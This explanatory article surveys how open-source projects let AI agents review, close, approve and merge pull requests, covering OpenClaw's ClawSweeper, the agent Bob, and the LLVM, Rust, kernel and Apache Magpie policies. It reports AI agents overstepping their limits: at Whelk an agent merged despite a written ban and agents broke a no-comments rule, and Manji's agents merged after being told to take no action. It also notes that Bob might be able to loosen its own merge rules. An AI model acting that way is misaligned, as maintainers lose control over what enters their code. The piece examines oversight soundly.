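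Giving an agent its own account also lets a developer approve pull requests that their agent opened, because the developer is no longer the author. GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent by not counting approval from the developer who requested the work. A project that uses another company's agent may have to set the same rule itself.

SLSA is a framework for securing the way software is built and distributed. According to Manji, under the working draft of its requirements for source code, two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch. On a plain reading, if only Copilot has approved a contributor's change, only one person has agreed to it, even if GitHub's requirement of one approval is satisfied. If one maintainer requests a change from Copilot and another approves it, there is a stronger case that two people have agreed, provided that the first maintainer has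 also read the result and agreed to it.

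## Where have agents been allowed to merge?

Copilot's approval can satisfy GitHub's rules, but a person still merges the pull request unless the project has turned on automatic merging. A few developers let an agent's verdict trigger the merge. The best-documented case is the open-source project OpenClaw, where for several months of 2026 a bot called ClawSweeper could repair a pull request and merge it after a maintainer asked. An agent called Bob merges its own changes without asking anyone, but only in one repository. Several other maintainers give agents nearly all the work but do the merging themselves.

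### Carrying an approved change through its tests

At PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, approving a change doesn't finish the job. Somebody has to start the tests on an outside contributor's code, come back hours later for the results, and work out whether the change caused each failure. ezyang (2026), in *mergedog*, describes a program that does this with help from Claude, which also drafted the post. Once a maintainer has approved a pull request, mergedog does the following:

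1. It checks that the latest commit is one that the maintainer approved or that mergedog made itself.
2. It starts the tests and waits for the results.
3. If any fail, Claude reads the logs and either commits a fix or concludes that the failures have nothing to do with the change.
4. If they pass, it brings the branch up to date when it is more than a week old, then starts a further set of tests.
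5. When those pass too, it posts a summary of everything Claude did and waits for a person to type the merge command.

One pull request had seven failures. Claude attributed three to a network timeout, one to a test that ran past its 30-minute limit, and three to a test already known to be unreliable, so it changed nothing. ezyang agreed and forced the merge. Another pull request crashed under Python 3.14 and broke a formatting rule. Claude fixed both problems in about four minutes, which avoided a days-long exchange with the contributor.

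A person still makes the final decision, but mergedog trusts its own commits, so the final code can include lines that the maintainer who approved the change earlier never saw. Whoever types the merge command has the last chance to read those lines before they are merged. ezyang chose both examples, so they show what the tool can do but not how often Claude dismisses a genuine failure.

### How ClawSweeper reviews and closes

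Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on people's own devices, as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026 its repository had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

Outsiders soon sent OpenClaw far more code than anybody could read. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) counted two pull requests a week in December and 3,400 a week by February, or about one every three minutes. The share merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells a review agent and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so the company gains if maintainers feel overwhelmed, but the pull requests are public and anyone can recount them.

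Steinberger responded by running more agents. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), he describes running about 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the cloud to review every pull request and issue. When a fix reaches the main branch, ClawSweeper eventually finds the old issue and closes it with a reference to the fix. Steinberger presents this as an experiment in building software "if tokens don't matter", meaning if the cost of running a language model were not a concern. In the quoted passage, he doesn't mention agents merging changes without him.

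As of November 2026, the README for OpenClaw's *clawsweeper* says the tool reviews and acts in separate stages. In the first, Codex reads an issue or pull request and writes a report with a decision and the evidence for it. Codex has no credentials for changing anything on GitHub. In the second, an ordinary program checks the report against fixed rules and carries out any closure that passes.

The bot checks new and recently active items every hour, quieter ones less than 30 days old every day, and older inactive issues every week. It may propose closing an item only for one of these reasons:

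- The main branch already does what the item asks for.
- The bot can't reproduce the problem on the current main branch.
- The request belongs in ClawHub, the project's separate home for skills and plugins.
- Another issue or pull request duplicates or replaces it.
- The pull request consists mostly of unrelated or unmergeable changes.
- An outsider's pull request has a low rating, its author never supplied the requested proof that it works, and nobody has touched it for 14 days.
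- An outsider has abandoned a pull request for 30 days.
- The request is clear, but nobody can act on it in this repository.
- The item is too incoherent to act on.
- The issue is more than 60 days old and has too little information for anyone to verify it.

The project also has a rule for closing pull requests of more than 50,000 changed lines before any model reads them.

Some of these reasons are much easier to check than others. If the main branch already contains a feature, the bot can point to the code. Failure to reproduce a bug is much weaker evidence, since agents often can't reproduce real bugs. The project appears to allow for this difference. By default, the bot may close an item immediately after a review only if the change is already on the main branch, a better duplicate exists, or the pull request can't be merged. Closures for other reasons wait for a later scheduled run.

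Before closing anything, the second program fetches the item from GitHub again. If a user has added the missing steps to a bug report since the review, the program leaves the report open until Codex has reviewed it again. It also leaves an issue open if somebody has an unfinished pull request meant to fix it, and it won't close one pull request in favour of another that lacks proof or can't merge cleanly. This check catches decisions that have gone out of date, but if Codex misunderstood a report and nobody has updated it since, the program still closes it.

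ClawSweeper gives maintainers' own items more protection. It may close them only after verifying that the main branch already contains the requested change. Until mid-October 2026 it also excluded them from its automatic reviews, though it now reviews new ones like anyone else's. The exclusion is sensible because a maintainer who files a vague issue probably knows what it means. But it also means that almost all wrongful closures affect outsiders, who usually can't reopen an item the project has closed.

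One optional rule, off by default, lets the bot propose closing an outsider's feature if no maintainer has confirmed that the project wants it, even when the code is correct and well tested. The pull request that renames a function's argument could easily fall under this rule. A model then doesn't have to assess whether the new name is worth the disruption, but an outsider whose idea no maintainer has noticed gets the same result as one whose idea they rejected.

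### Did it close 4,000 issues in one day?

Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reports an original backlog of roughly 5,000 issues and more than 4,000 pull requests, with up to 50 copies of Codex working through it at once. The one-day total is hard to check because the bot's README was also a live dashboard, and Remote OpenClaw, a third-party blog, warns that its counts changed quickly and that any figure taken from it is a snapshot.

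The speed is plausible. Under the November settings, the program waits two seconds between closures, so 4,000 closures would involve a little over two hours of waiting, although the settings may have been different earlier in the year. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) listed 15,595 archived closed records across three repositories on 1 May, but the archive includes items that others had closed, so this total doesn't show how many the bot closed.

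The README doesn't give the number of closed items that people later reopened, although the bot detects these and moves them back to its open list.

### From a maintainer's command to a merge

ClawSweeper could merge as well as close. OpenClaw's instructions from May 2026 already let its scripts merge. A later version, OpenClaw's *clawsweeper*, shows how the process worked in early September.

A maintainer started it by commenting "@clawsweeper automerge" on a pull request. The bot ignored the comment if an ordinary contributor wrote it. Otherwise it went through this loop:

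1. It labelled the pull request and reviewed the latest revision.
2. If the review found problems, a Codex agent changed the code, and the bot reviewed the new revision. It could make one repair to each revision and ten to the whole pull request.
3. A script merged the pull request if the exact latest revision had passed the review and its tests, GitHub found no conflicts, the author hadn't marked it as a draft, and nobody had added a label asking for human review.

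Maintainers also had to turn on two switches before the script could merge anything, one for merging in general and one for merging in response to this command. Both were off by default. If a pull request passed while they were off, the bot labelled it "merge-ready" and left it for a person. Maintainers could use "autofix" to run the same loop without merging, or "stop" to add the human-review label.

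The instructions told agents to change a switch only with explicit authority for that period, and to record its earlier state first. They also warned against closing every switch to clean up, because another maintainer might have left one open on purpose. The same file contained the commands that open the switches, so an agent working through a maintainer's account could have opened them itself, with only a written rule to prevent it.

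The command falls between confirming a single merge and granting a standing permission. The maintainer chose the pull request but may not have seen the code that the bot would merge. Suppose a maintainer agrees to the renamed argument and types the command. The review finds a caller that still uses the old name, so the repair agent makes the function accept both names. The new revision passes and the script merges it. The project now has to support two names for the argument, though no person decided that it should.

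Ten repairs also allow up to eleven reviews, and a bug can get through if the review agent misses it just once. The same risk arises when an author keeps asking Copilot for an approval, but it is smaller with repairs, because the repair agent will usually remove a bug that a review flags. The risk remains for bugs that the review agent can notice but the repair agent can't fix.

According to OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow*, a July 2026 document for contributors, a positive review result is "supporting evidence, not maintainer approval", and maintainers still decide whether and when to merge. This makes sense for most pull requests, where a contributor might otherwise treat a positive result as a promise to merge. It fits automatic merging less well, because the maintainer had already made the decision before the review, and the positive result was one of the last conditions for the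 merge.

OpenClaw's *Review And Validation*, a guide on a site of maintainer reports, accordingly recommends automatic merging only for "trusted, bounded PRs". For work that is ambiguous, still changing or critical to a release, it advises maintainers to use an agent session they can steer, or GitHub's own merge button. This standard would allow automatic merging of the formatting fix but not the renamed argument, at least until somebody had settled the design.

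By late November the README listed the repair, autofix and automerge commands as retired. OpenClaw doesn't explain why, although the README does say that the project dropped another feature, the automatic review of individual commits, because it had no successful runs in the preceding month. Automatic merging may have ended because it caused damage, because hardly anyone used it, or because the maintainers preferred to merge from their own agent sessions. Neither the README nor the instructions give the number of pull requests that the bot merged, so neither its months of operation nor its retirement is evidence of how well agents merge.

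### Bob merges its own pull requests

Bob is an agent from the gptme project that opens 20 to 40 pull requests a month. Its human collaborator, Erik, has a day job building gptme.ai and couldn't review them all. Bob (2026), in *Autonomous PR Management*, a post written in the agent's own voice, describes the rule that the two now work under. Bob may merge these changes without asking:

| Type of change | Why the policy treats it as safe |
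|---|---|
| New tests and corrections to tests | If the tests pass, the change works |
| Small corrections to "lessons", files that guide Bob's behaviour | Automated checks validate the files |
| Task records and journal entries | They are bookkeeping |
| Internal scripts and packages | Tests run before the merge |
| Documentation other than specifications | The risk is low |

Erik has to review changes to the documents that control Bob in every session, to CI and bot settings, and to anything involving security or infrastructure. He also reviews public writing such as blog posts. Bob may merge only in its own workspace repository, so a person must always merge its pull requests to gptme.

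An ordinary script looks for eligible pull requests every ten minutes. It checks that all the changed files belong to permitted categories, that no test has failed or is still running, and that Greptile's review agent has reviewed the code and left no unresolved objections. If anything is uncertain, the script does not merge the pull request. The merge decision works much like a Renovate rule, except that it depends on one language model's review of code written by another.

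Pull request 421, which limited how many pull requests could be open in each repository, was the first change to complete the whole process. Greptile found two minor problems, Bob fixed them, a second review found nothing, and the script merged the change on 16 March 2026. The whole process took about 45 minutes.

The post opens with Bob's 147th merged pull request, but that does not mean all 147 were merged automatically. If pull request 421 was the first to go through the full process, and did so on the day the post appeared, most of the 147 must have been merged some other way. The post gives detailed evidence of how the system works, but it includes only one full run.

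It also reports a bug in the script, which counted every unresolved objection from earlier reviews, even after Bob had fixed the problem and Greptile had approved the new code. Every pull request that needed a second review got stuck, though the bug let no bad code through. The script didn't log the reason, so nobody noticed for a while.

The repaired script is less cautious than the original. It now ignores objections older than the latest review, whether or not Bob has dealt with them. If Greptile finds a bug in one review and misses it in the next, the objection no longer blocks the merge. The project could keep both protections by requiring someone to mark each old objection as resolved and give a reason.

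Some of the categories are also riskier than they look in the table. A new test can pass because it checks nothing, as many did in Qi and colleagues' study of performance fixes. The script that determines what Bob may merge is in the same folder as the monitoring script Bob changed in pull request 421, which counted as internal tooling. The post doesn't say whether the merge script also counts as tooling or is bot configuration, which Erik must review. If it is tooling, Bob could loosen its own limits without asking him. The status of lessons is similarly unclear, because they guide the agent's behaviour and the post elsewhere rules out Bob changing its own instructions.

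Erik worries that the arrangement encourages many small pull requests instead of one useful one, which he calls the "ants" problem. Bob's reports on how often it merges its own work can help Erik spot this. But the post also treats a higher self-merge rate as the next goal, and the easiest way for an agent to raise that rate is to split its work into small, permitted pieces.

All of this is reasonable for a workspace that exists mainly for one agent. If Bob merges a faulty script, Bob and Erik deal with the consequences. A library that thousands of programs install would need much stronger evidence. Apache Magpie's exception for automatic merging doesn't cover scripts.

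### What a company can do that a project can't

On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes the makers of Spawn, a product in which people build games with an AI called Savi. Their agents change the live code directly and release it every hour. When Savi or a user finds a bug, an agent decides whether to fix it, leave it, or treat it as a design question that needs a decision. Users who report a bug often get a fix within an hour. The company treats an hour without a release as an incident of the highest severity.

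No open-source project described here has delegated as much to agents. This account comes from the company itself, though, and its circumstances favour delegation in several ways. One is that Spawn runs on the company's servers, so a new release replaces a bad version for every user. A library's maintainers can withdraw a bad version from download, but it stays in programs that already use it.

Spawn also sees when something goes wrong, because its agents read every error, bug report and metric. About 60% of their work starts with one of these or a feature request. A library runs inside other people's software, so its maintainers usually learn of a fault only if someone reports it. A bad merge that would set off an alarm at Spawn within minutes might therefore go unnoticed in a library for months.

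Companies and volunteer projects also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. If Spawn's agents break a game, the company loses customers and can pay people to repair the damage. When a volunteer project merges a mistake, most of the harm falls on users who had no say in the policy, and the maintainers may be asleep or at work. Companies also don't normally accept code from anonymous strangers, who submit many of a popular library's pull requests. Good results at a company would show that agents can merge safely with quick rollback and close monitoring, but few volunteer projects have either.

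### Stopping at the merge

Allen Hutchison's company, Vycari, has a pipeline that triages issues, plans the work and builds pull requests overnight, but never merges them. In *The Agent That Never Merges*, Hutchison (2026) connects this limit with the principle of trust behind the company's product. Vercel's AI SDK team also requires a person for every merge, although agents do most of the work leading up to it.

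Julien Déramond has built a more elaborate version for the roughly ten repositories he maintains in his spare time, including Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026), a set of Claude agents has done most of the work on them since 3 October 2026, but he reviews and merges the pull requests himself.

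One Claude session, which he calls the conductor, plans the work and hands each task to another agent. Simple tasks go to a small model and difficult ones to larger models. The conductor never writes code. A database records the tasks, their progress and unanswered questions, so a new session can pick up where the last one stopped.

The agents follow a protocol of about 460 lines, which covers where they may work, what they may write on GitHub, and how to describe a pull request and ask for a decision. They ask Déramond one question at a time, with the background, the options and a recommendation. He also limits how much can be waiting for him in each repository. For Bootstrap, the agents work in a repository that he shares with Mark Otto, the toolkit's co-creator, where they analyse every open item and prepare a fix if it needs one. Nothing appears in public until a maintainer agrees to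 it.

These rules came from an earlier project, in which Claude opened about 80 pull requests for Déramond in eight days and reviewing them was the slow part. He reviewed them in between work on Bootstrap or on his phone in the subway. Requiring a person to merge doesn't guarantee a careful review, and Déramond's limit on how much work can be waiting probably protects his projects as much as his right to merge does.

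In *Vibe maintainer*, Yegge (2026) reports handling nearly 50 contributor pull requests a day across two projects, seven days a week, with a median time to resolution of about 15 hours. If he spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each request would get about ten minutes, which is plenty for a formatting fix but not enough for a change to a public interface.

Duncan Grazier, founder of the company Whelk, found that an instruction was not enough to keep agents from merging. Agents wrote most of the 2,364 commits in Whelk's repository in its first 108 days. He had told them in a file never to merge, but one did on 24 September 2026. Four days later he removed their merge permission on the server. Grazier (2026) reports in *Only the Human Merges* that no agent has merged in the seven weeks since.

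Grazier also told the agents in the same repository to write no comments in the code, but that rule was only a sentence in a file. Seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new comments. An agent has far more chances to write a comment than to merge, so the two counts don't show which rule the agents were more likely to break. But Manji's agents also merged after being told to take no action, and in both companies the agents had the permission needed to merge at the time. A maintainer who wants to keep control of merging should therefore withhold that permission instead of relying on the agent to follow a rule.

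### Nobody reports the reverts

Few projects appear to have deliberately let agents merge pull requests, but merging without a recorded human review is common. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Of these, 44.3% had no human review on GitHub. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor.

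These figures show that an agent merging under written limits isn't always replacing a careful human reader. They don't show that agents performed the merges. A developer may have read the code on their own computer before merging it, which leaves no review on GitHub. In other cases, an agent may have posted a review through a person's account.

The only open-source evidence on merges by agents themselves comes from OpenClaw, which has since retired the command, and Bob's workspace. Neither project reports how many of those merges people later reverted or traced to a bug, and ezyang's examples and the account from Spawn don't include that number either. Without it, nobody can compare an agent's merges with a maintainer's, even for formatting fixes.

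Bob's workspace would be the easiest place to start. Its journal records the time of every automatic merge, the types of file changed, and the state of the tests and review, so Erik could check which merges had to be reverted or repaired within, say, 90 days. He would need to compare them with changes of the same kind that he had merged himself. The policy sends risky changes to him, so comparing all of the agent's merges with all of his would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

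## What do open-source policies allow agents to decide?

Nobody has published how often agents' merges go wrong, so projects have written their rules without that evidence. Most of the rules apply to contributors, who may have to disclose that they used AI or show that they understand the code. A few projects also have rules for agents that work on the maintainers' side. These projects disagree about whether an agent may post a comment that no person has read and whether it may ever merge code.

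### Most rules are for contributors

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, examined the published rules of 67 open-source projects and communities as of February 2026. They began with the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, left out those that weren't software, and found 37 projects with explicit rules on generative AI. They found the other 30 by following links from those rules. They then sorted all 67 by their main approach:

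- 40 (59.7%) accept AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure and a person who answers for it.
- 14 (20.9%) keep some or all AI-generated work out.
- 13 (19.4%) apply their usual quality standards, whatever tools the contributor used.

The sample skews towards popular projects with written policies, and the researchers warn against treating it as representative of open source in general.

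Yang and colleagues also identified 12 strategies in these rules, including bans, disclosure, proof that a change works, and limits on how many pull requests a newcomer may have open. None of the 12 covers whether a project's own agent may approve or merge a change, so the study can't show how common the rules in the rest of this section are. The closest strategy is the instructions that some projects write for AI tools. For example, JabRef, a reference manager, tells agents never to commit generated code without human review.

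A strict rule on AI-generated contributions can still allow agents to act as maintainers. The QEMU project, which develops a hardware emulator, declines contributions it believes contain AI-generated content because the copyright status of such content is unsettled. This rule wouldn't prevent an agent from merging a patch written by a person, since the agent would add no code of its own.

### A person confirms each action

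Apache Magpie has the most detailed rules for maintainers' agents. It first drafted them on 7 May 2026, as a baseline that other projects could adopt, and organised them into six principles:

1. A person confirms every change of state.
2. The agent runs in a sandbox.
3. The tools don't tie a project to one model vendor or one form of governance.
4. The agent's instructions are ordinary text that maintainers can read and correct.
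5. A person reviews everything the agent writes to the project or sends to others.
6. Private material, such as security reports, goes only to models that the project has approved.

Under these rules, the maintainer is always a human and may be someone who only triages. A change of state is anything observable outside the maintainer's own computer. Each confirmation authorises one specific change, and the maintainer must give it in the same session that the agent proposes the change.

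Suppose an agent triages the pull request that renames an argument. It might propose adding a breaking-change label, posting a comment that links to an older discussion, requesting release notes, and closing a duplicate. The maintainer can accept the label and the comment and refuse the rest. The agent then carries out the accepted actions without further reasoning, so that it doesn't add anything the maintainer hasn't approved.

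The definition of a confirmation excludes "yes to all", which seems to conflict with the one-key shortcut for accepting a batch. They are consistent if "yes to all" means agreeing to proposals the maintainer hasn't seen, because the agent must show every item before the maintainer accepts the batch.

The rules on outgoing messages are stricter. The agent saves an email in the drafts folder, and the maintainer opens and sends it from there. The drafting tool must not be able to send email, even after a delay that gives someone time to cancel. For a GitHub review, the agent must show the finished text as readers will see it, instead of a summary such as "a review with three comments". For a pull request, the agent fills in the web page and the maintainer submits it.

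Apache Magpie also requires an audit log. Each entry records the time, the maintainer's identity, the proposal, the change that followed and the set of instructions the agent was using. Such a log would have helped Manji, who couldn't tell which approvals under his name were his own decisions and which he had left to an agent. It would show that he had confirmed an approval, but not whether he had read the code.

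Confirmation takes time, which limits how much work an agent can save. The document gives the example of an agent that triages 200 pull requests in ten minutes, or three seconds each. If the maintainer spends 30 seconds confirming each proposal, confirming them all takes 100 minutes. That may still be much faster than triage by hand, but confirmation takes up most of the time.

LLVM, a collection of compiler tools that many programming languages use, has a shorter rule with a similar effect. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, such as the GitHub agent that people call by writing "@claude". The ban also covers automated reviewers that publish comments on pull requests without a human check, but LLVM accepts review tools that people choose to use and that keep a person in the loop. Gaby, which posts links on new Go issues within a minute or two, would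 break LLVM's rule.

The two projects have different reasons for their rules. Apache Magpie wants to protect the maintainer's authority, because a project's users trust a change on the strength of the committer's name. LLVM mainly wants to protect reviewers' attention. It expects each contribution to be worth the effort of reviewing it, and calls contributions that fall short "extractive". An agent that posted only short, accurate comments would satisfy LLVM's concern but not Apache Magpie's.

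### Exceptions for routine changes

Both projects have made an exception to human confirmation. Apache Magpie's is the bolder of the two, because it lets an agent merge some routine changes after two release cycles of supervised use. Besides formatting, licence headers and broken links, a project may list lint fixes (corrections of style errors that a checker finds) and updates to named dependencies, but never security changes. The supervised period has to cover triage, mentoring contributors and drafting fixes. There are two further conditions:

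- An evaluation of contributors' sentiment has found the project healthier. It looks at the tone of discussions, the time to a first reply, whether first-time contributors come back, and the load on reviewers.
- The project logs every automatic merge, and a maintainer can revert it with one keystroke.

This exception is a standing permission. Elsewhere, the same document forbids any setting that approves every proposal of a given class in advance, and a list of classes that an agent may merge is such a setting. Apache Magpie acknowledges this and calls the list an explicit exception under a much stricter contract, so the text doesn't contradict itself. The document justifies the exception on the grounds that human attention adds little to changes such as formatting fixes. That is hard to reconcile with the main principle, because if the project's trust is based on a committer's signature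 on every change, a formatting fix needs one too. The justification weighs the benefit of human review against the effort it takes, and it would apply to more kinds of change as agents improved.

The limits therefore depend on the list and on the evidence that a project collects before it turns on the exception, and both leave room for interpretation. Two release cycles might last two weeks in one project and a year in another. A dependency update that fixes a security hole belongs to both a permitted class and a forbidden one. The conditions also don't require projects to confirm a change's class with a check that doesn't use a language model, such as running a formatter. And a one-keystroke revert doesn't undo the change for users who have already installed the release.

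Evaluating contributors' sentiment is the most unusual condition and probably the most useful. An agent could easily halve a project's reply times while driving newcomers away. The project could detect this by tracking whether first-time contributors return, although a small project may have too few of them to learn much in two release cycles.

Apache Magpie lists the principles as "Implemented", meaning its own software follows them. Before calling them "Stable", it wants comments from outside maintainers and trials in at least three projects. One Apache project would use the agents to handle security reports from start to finish, another would use them only for triage and mentoring, and at least one project would come from outside the foundation. The two Apache trials wouldn't test automatic merging, and the plan doesn't specify what the outside project would run. So the exception may become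 "Stable" without anyone having tried it.

LLVM's exception covers a bot that repairs build files. Bazel is a tool that builds software from a precise list of what each part depends on. LLVM's contributors don't have to keep the Bazel files working, but Google relies on them, and its staff were fixing them by hand several times a day. In *AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, a team at Google proposed a bot that works as follows:

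1. It waits until the Bazel build changes from passing to failing.
2. It tries a conventional tool, dwyu, which adds missing dependencies without using a language model.
3. If that fails, it gives the error and the change that caused it to an AI agent, which edits the Bazel files.
4. It builds the result, and sends the agent back to try again if the build fails. After repeated failures it gives up.
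5. If the build passes, an ordinary script opens a pull request, which a person reviews and merges.

The team tried the agent on every Bazel failure between 1 November and 15 December 2025. It produced fixes for about 85% of them. More than 80% of the fixes were identical to what people had written, and some of the others added unnecessary dependencies. The team ran this test without dwyu, which could have handled around 40% of the failures, so the agent's real contribution is less than 85%. The proposers reported these figures themselves, but they published the fixes for others to inspect, and rebuilding the code is a good check for a fix meant only to make the build pass.

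Most of the objections were about who would do the work. One developer suggested that the bot prepare the fix and a person submit it, which would have followed the policy LLVM was then drafting. Others worried about the burden on reviewers, the licences of the code the model was trained on, and a bot creating branches in the main repository. The proposers answered that a few people at Google already did over 85% of Bazel reviews, so the people who wanted the bot would check its work. Another developer asked LLVM to publish the bot's scripts and prompts and ensure that the bot could change only the Bazel folder.

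To open its pull requests, the bot needs permission to write to any branch, because GitHub offers nothing narrower. The script around the agent restricts it to its own branches and one folder, so people outside Google had reason to want to read that script.

The LLVM Project Council approved the Bazel build fixer bot because people still review its pull requests and accept responsibility for them, but said the decision set no precedent. The exception, still the only one, entered the written policy in March 2026 through Reid Kleckner's change, *Add exception to AI tool policy for Bazel build fixer* (2026).

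The bot may open pull requests, as any GitHub user can. LLVM debated even this permission, although a rule-based bot that updates the files for another build system already pushes changes directly to the main branch. LLVM thus gives a program with fixed rules a power that it withholds from one with a language model. This distinction is reasonable because anyone who reads the rule-based program can work out what it will do.

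### Can an agent count as a reviewer?

In May 2026, Linux kernel developers argued about whether an agent can review code. A reviewer who is satisfied with a kernel patch offers a "Reviewed-by" line with their name, which becomes part of the patch's permanent record. Sashiko, an agent that comments on kernel patches, issued one in its own name. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a bot can't make such a statement and promised to reject every such line.

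Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, asked where the rules forbade it. He had seen Sashiko find real bugs in patches that people had already reviewed, and he trusted its feedback significantly more than human reviews. Kozlowski thought 80–90% of its findings were false alarms, but Roeck replied that 80–90% of the ones he had seen were correct. Both figures were rough impressions, and the two men may have been reading reviews of different kinds of code.

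The quality of the reviews didn't settle the dispute, because most of the other arguments would apply to a perfect reviewer as well:

- Ryabitsev (2026) argued that the tag brings a binding responsibility for the change. Kernel tools often copy later messages about the code to everyone who reviewed it, and a bot's address may lead to nobody.
- Laurent Pinchart pointed out that the kernel tolerates weak reviews from newcomers because the newcomers improve. A bot doesn't learn from a maintainer's reply in the same way, even if its developers later improve it.
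- Vlastimil Babka, whom Brown (2026) quoted, noted that the kernel doesn't credit its test robots on every patch that passes their tests. In his view, review also means more than finding no bugs.

Corbet (2026), who wrote the original definition of the "Reviewed-by" tag, admitted that no one was thinking about automated reviewers at the time. He had people in mind, though, and suggested a separate "Scanned-by" tag for tools. Kozlowski then sent a patch, *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person* (2026), which restricts "Reviewed-by" to a person "with known identity" who has done the work. Corbet accepted it on 25 May, nine days after the argument began.

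The new rule doesn't stop Sashiko from commenting or maintainers from acting on its comments. A person may also use Sashiko and then offer a tag in their own name. Kernel maintainers still have to judge how much each person's tag is worth.

Rust took a similar position. On 5 August 2026, Nelson (2026) announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that five of the project's teams had adopted common rules for its main repository. Under the project's *LLM Usage Policy*, every review by a language model is advisory and must not be treated as sufficient reason to merge or reject a change. OpenClaw also told contributors that a positive review from its ClawSweeper bot counted as evidence but did not amount to approval.

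Rust allows bots that post reviews, under these conditions:

- A maintainer has approved the bot once. Nobody has to approve each review.
- The bot has its own account, clearly marked as a language model, and any user can block it.
- Its comments can't hold up a pull request. A reviewer who wants the author to act on one has to endorse it and answer for that judgement.

Under Rust's last condition, a person has to choose which of a bot's comments matter. Otherwise, even if the bot's review is only advisory, a contributor who can't tell which of its 15 comments the maintainers care about may feel obliged to fix all of them, and the bot has in effect set the conditions for the merge.

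A Rust team may decide that some code needs no review, but it may not accept a language model's review in place of a person's, even though an agent's review should catch more bugs than none. One argument for the rule is that a change approved only by an agent can look as though somebody had understood it, while an unreviewed change is easy to recognise. Nelson gives a broader reason, that most of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea and what the code should become. The policy aims to preserve people's understanding of the compiler as well as its quality.

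This makes Rust's review queue longer. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote the announcement, and the project has long had more people who want to write code than are willing to review it. The project also limits the volume of AI-generated code. If language models created more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period, the project stops merging them for at least ten days, until the share drops below half again.

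Fedora, a Linux distribution, allows agents to do more. Its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) lets AI help human reviewers with analysis and suggestions, but AI may not be the "sole or final arbiter" of a substantive or subjective judgement on a contribution. This restriction does not apply to automated tests, spam filters and other objective checks. An earlier draft would have stopped AI from making the final decision on any contribution. In the discussion of that draft, *Council Policy Proposal*, one participant asked why Fedora should rule out a system that was right 99.999% of the time, and whether the objection was about ethics or quality. Fedora's council approved the policy in October 2025 after several weeks of debate. The draft had changed substantially by then, LWN reported in *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025).

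Under the final wording, an agent could probably accept the formatting fix, because a formatter can check it objectively, but it couldn't accept the renamed argument by itself. If a change needs two approvals and the agent gives one, whether the policy allows this may depend on who approves last. If a person does, the agent is neither the sole nor the final judge. But if the agent approves last and the platform merges automatically, the agent has arguably made the final judgement, even though the record contains the same two approvals. A project that borrows this clause, as Rocky Linux has, would do well to require that a person decide last.

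The first draft of LLVM's policy also relied heavily on Fedora's text, according to It's FOSS, a technology news site. LLVM's policy ended up stricter about review because, unlike Fedora's, it bars agents from posting suggestions before a person has read them.

### Who can sign for the code

In the Linux kernel, accepting a patch also involves a legal statement, the Developer Certificate of Origin, which declares that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Developers make this declaration by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids agents to add this line, because only humans can legally certify the declaration. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI produced, check that it complies with the licence, sign, and take full responsibility.

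The rule against agents signing off on patches is for contributors, but it affects maintainers too. A kernel maintainer who accepts a patch adds their own sign-off before passing it on, so that the record shows everyone who handled it. An agent that took over this job would have to either break the rule or leave a gap in the record. Although the kernel has no rule about merging, its sign-off rule makes it very hard for an agent to accept patches by itself.

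Better models won't remove this limit, because an agent could catch every bug in a patch and still have no legal standing to certify where the code came from. However, a project with a similar sign-off could let an agent merge changes that people had already signed, if it didn't require maintainers to sign them too.

A signature is also only a line of text, so a maintainer can tell an agent to type it, just as Manji's agents submitted approvals through his account. The rule can't guarantee that the maintainer has read the patch, but it makes clear who is responsible for it. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the document to the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the developer Sasha Levin offered to write down what the maintainers agreed on but didn't commit to enforcing it. The document came out with Linux 7.0.

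The same document tells AI assistants never to send anything themselves, yet Sashiko emails its reviews to the kernel's mailing lists. The instruction is part of a procedure for finding and fixing bugs and is meant to spare maintainers unverified reports. It doesn't mention agents that review other people's patches, so the kernel's written rules on assistants don't cover Sashiko's emails.

### The rules side by side

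In this table, "silent" means the policy has no rule on the matter, so it neither permits nor bans it. "With confirmation" means a person must approve the particular action first.

| Project | Comment | Close | Approve | Merge | Who is accountable | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Magpie | With confirmation | With confirmation | With confirmation | With confirmation, or automatically for listed classes | The maintainer | First draft May 2026 |
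| Fedora | Yes, to help reviewers | Silent on issues; may not be the sole or final judge of a contribution | Not as sole or final judge, except for objective checks | An automated system may carry out a decision that a person authorised | The person who authorises the action | October 2025 |
| LLVM | With confirmation | With confirmation | With confirmation | With confirmation; people merge the Bazel bot's fixes | The contributor, or the reviewers for the Bazel bot | Bazel exception March 2026 |
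| Linux kernel | Silent on review agents | Silent | May not give a "Reviewed-by" tag | Silent, but an agent may not sign off | The person who submits the code | Linux 7.0; review rule May 2026 |
| Rust (five teams) | Yes, from an approved and separate account | Silent on issues; an AI review alone can't reject a change | Advisory only | Not on the strength of an AI review | Authors for their code, reviewers for comments they endorse | August 2026 |

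LLVM's entries for closing, approving and merging follow from its general ban on unapproved actions, since it has no separate rule for each.

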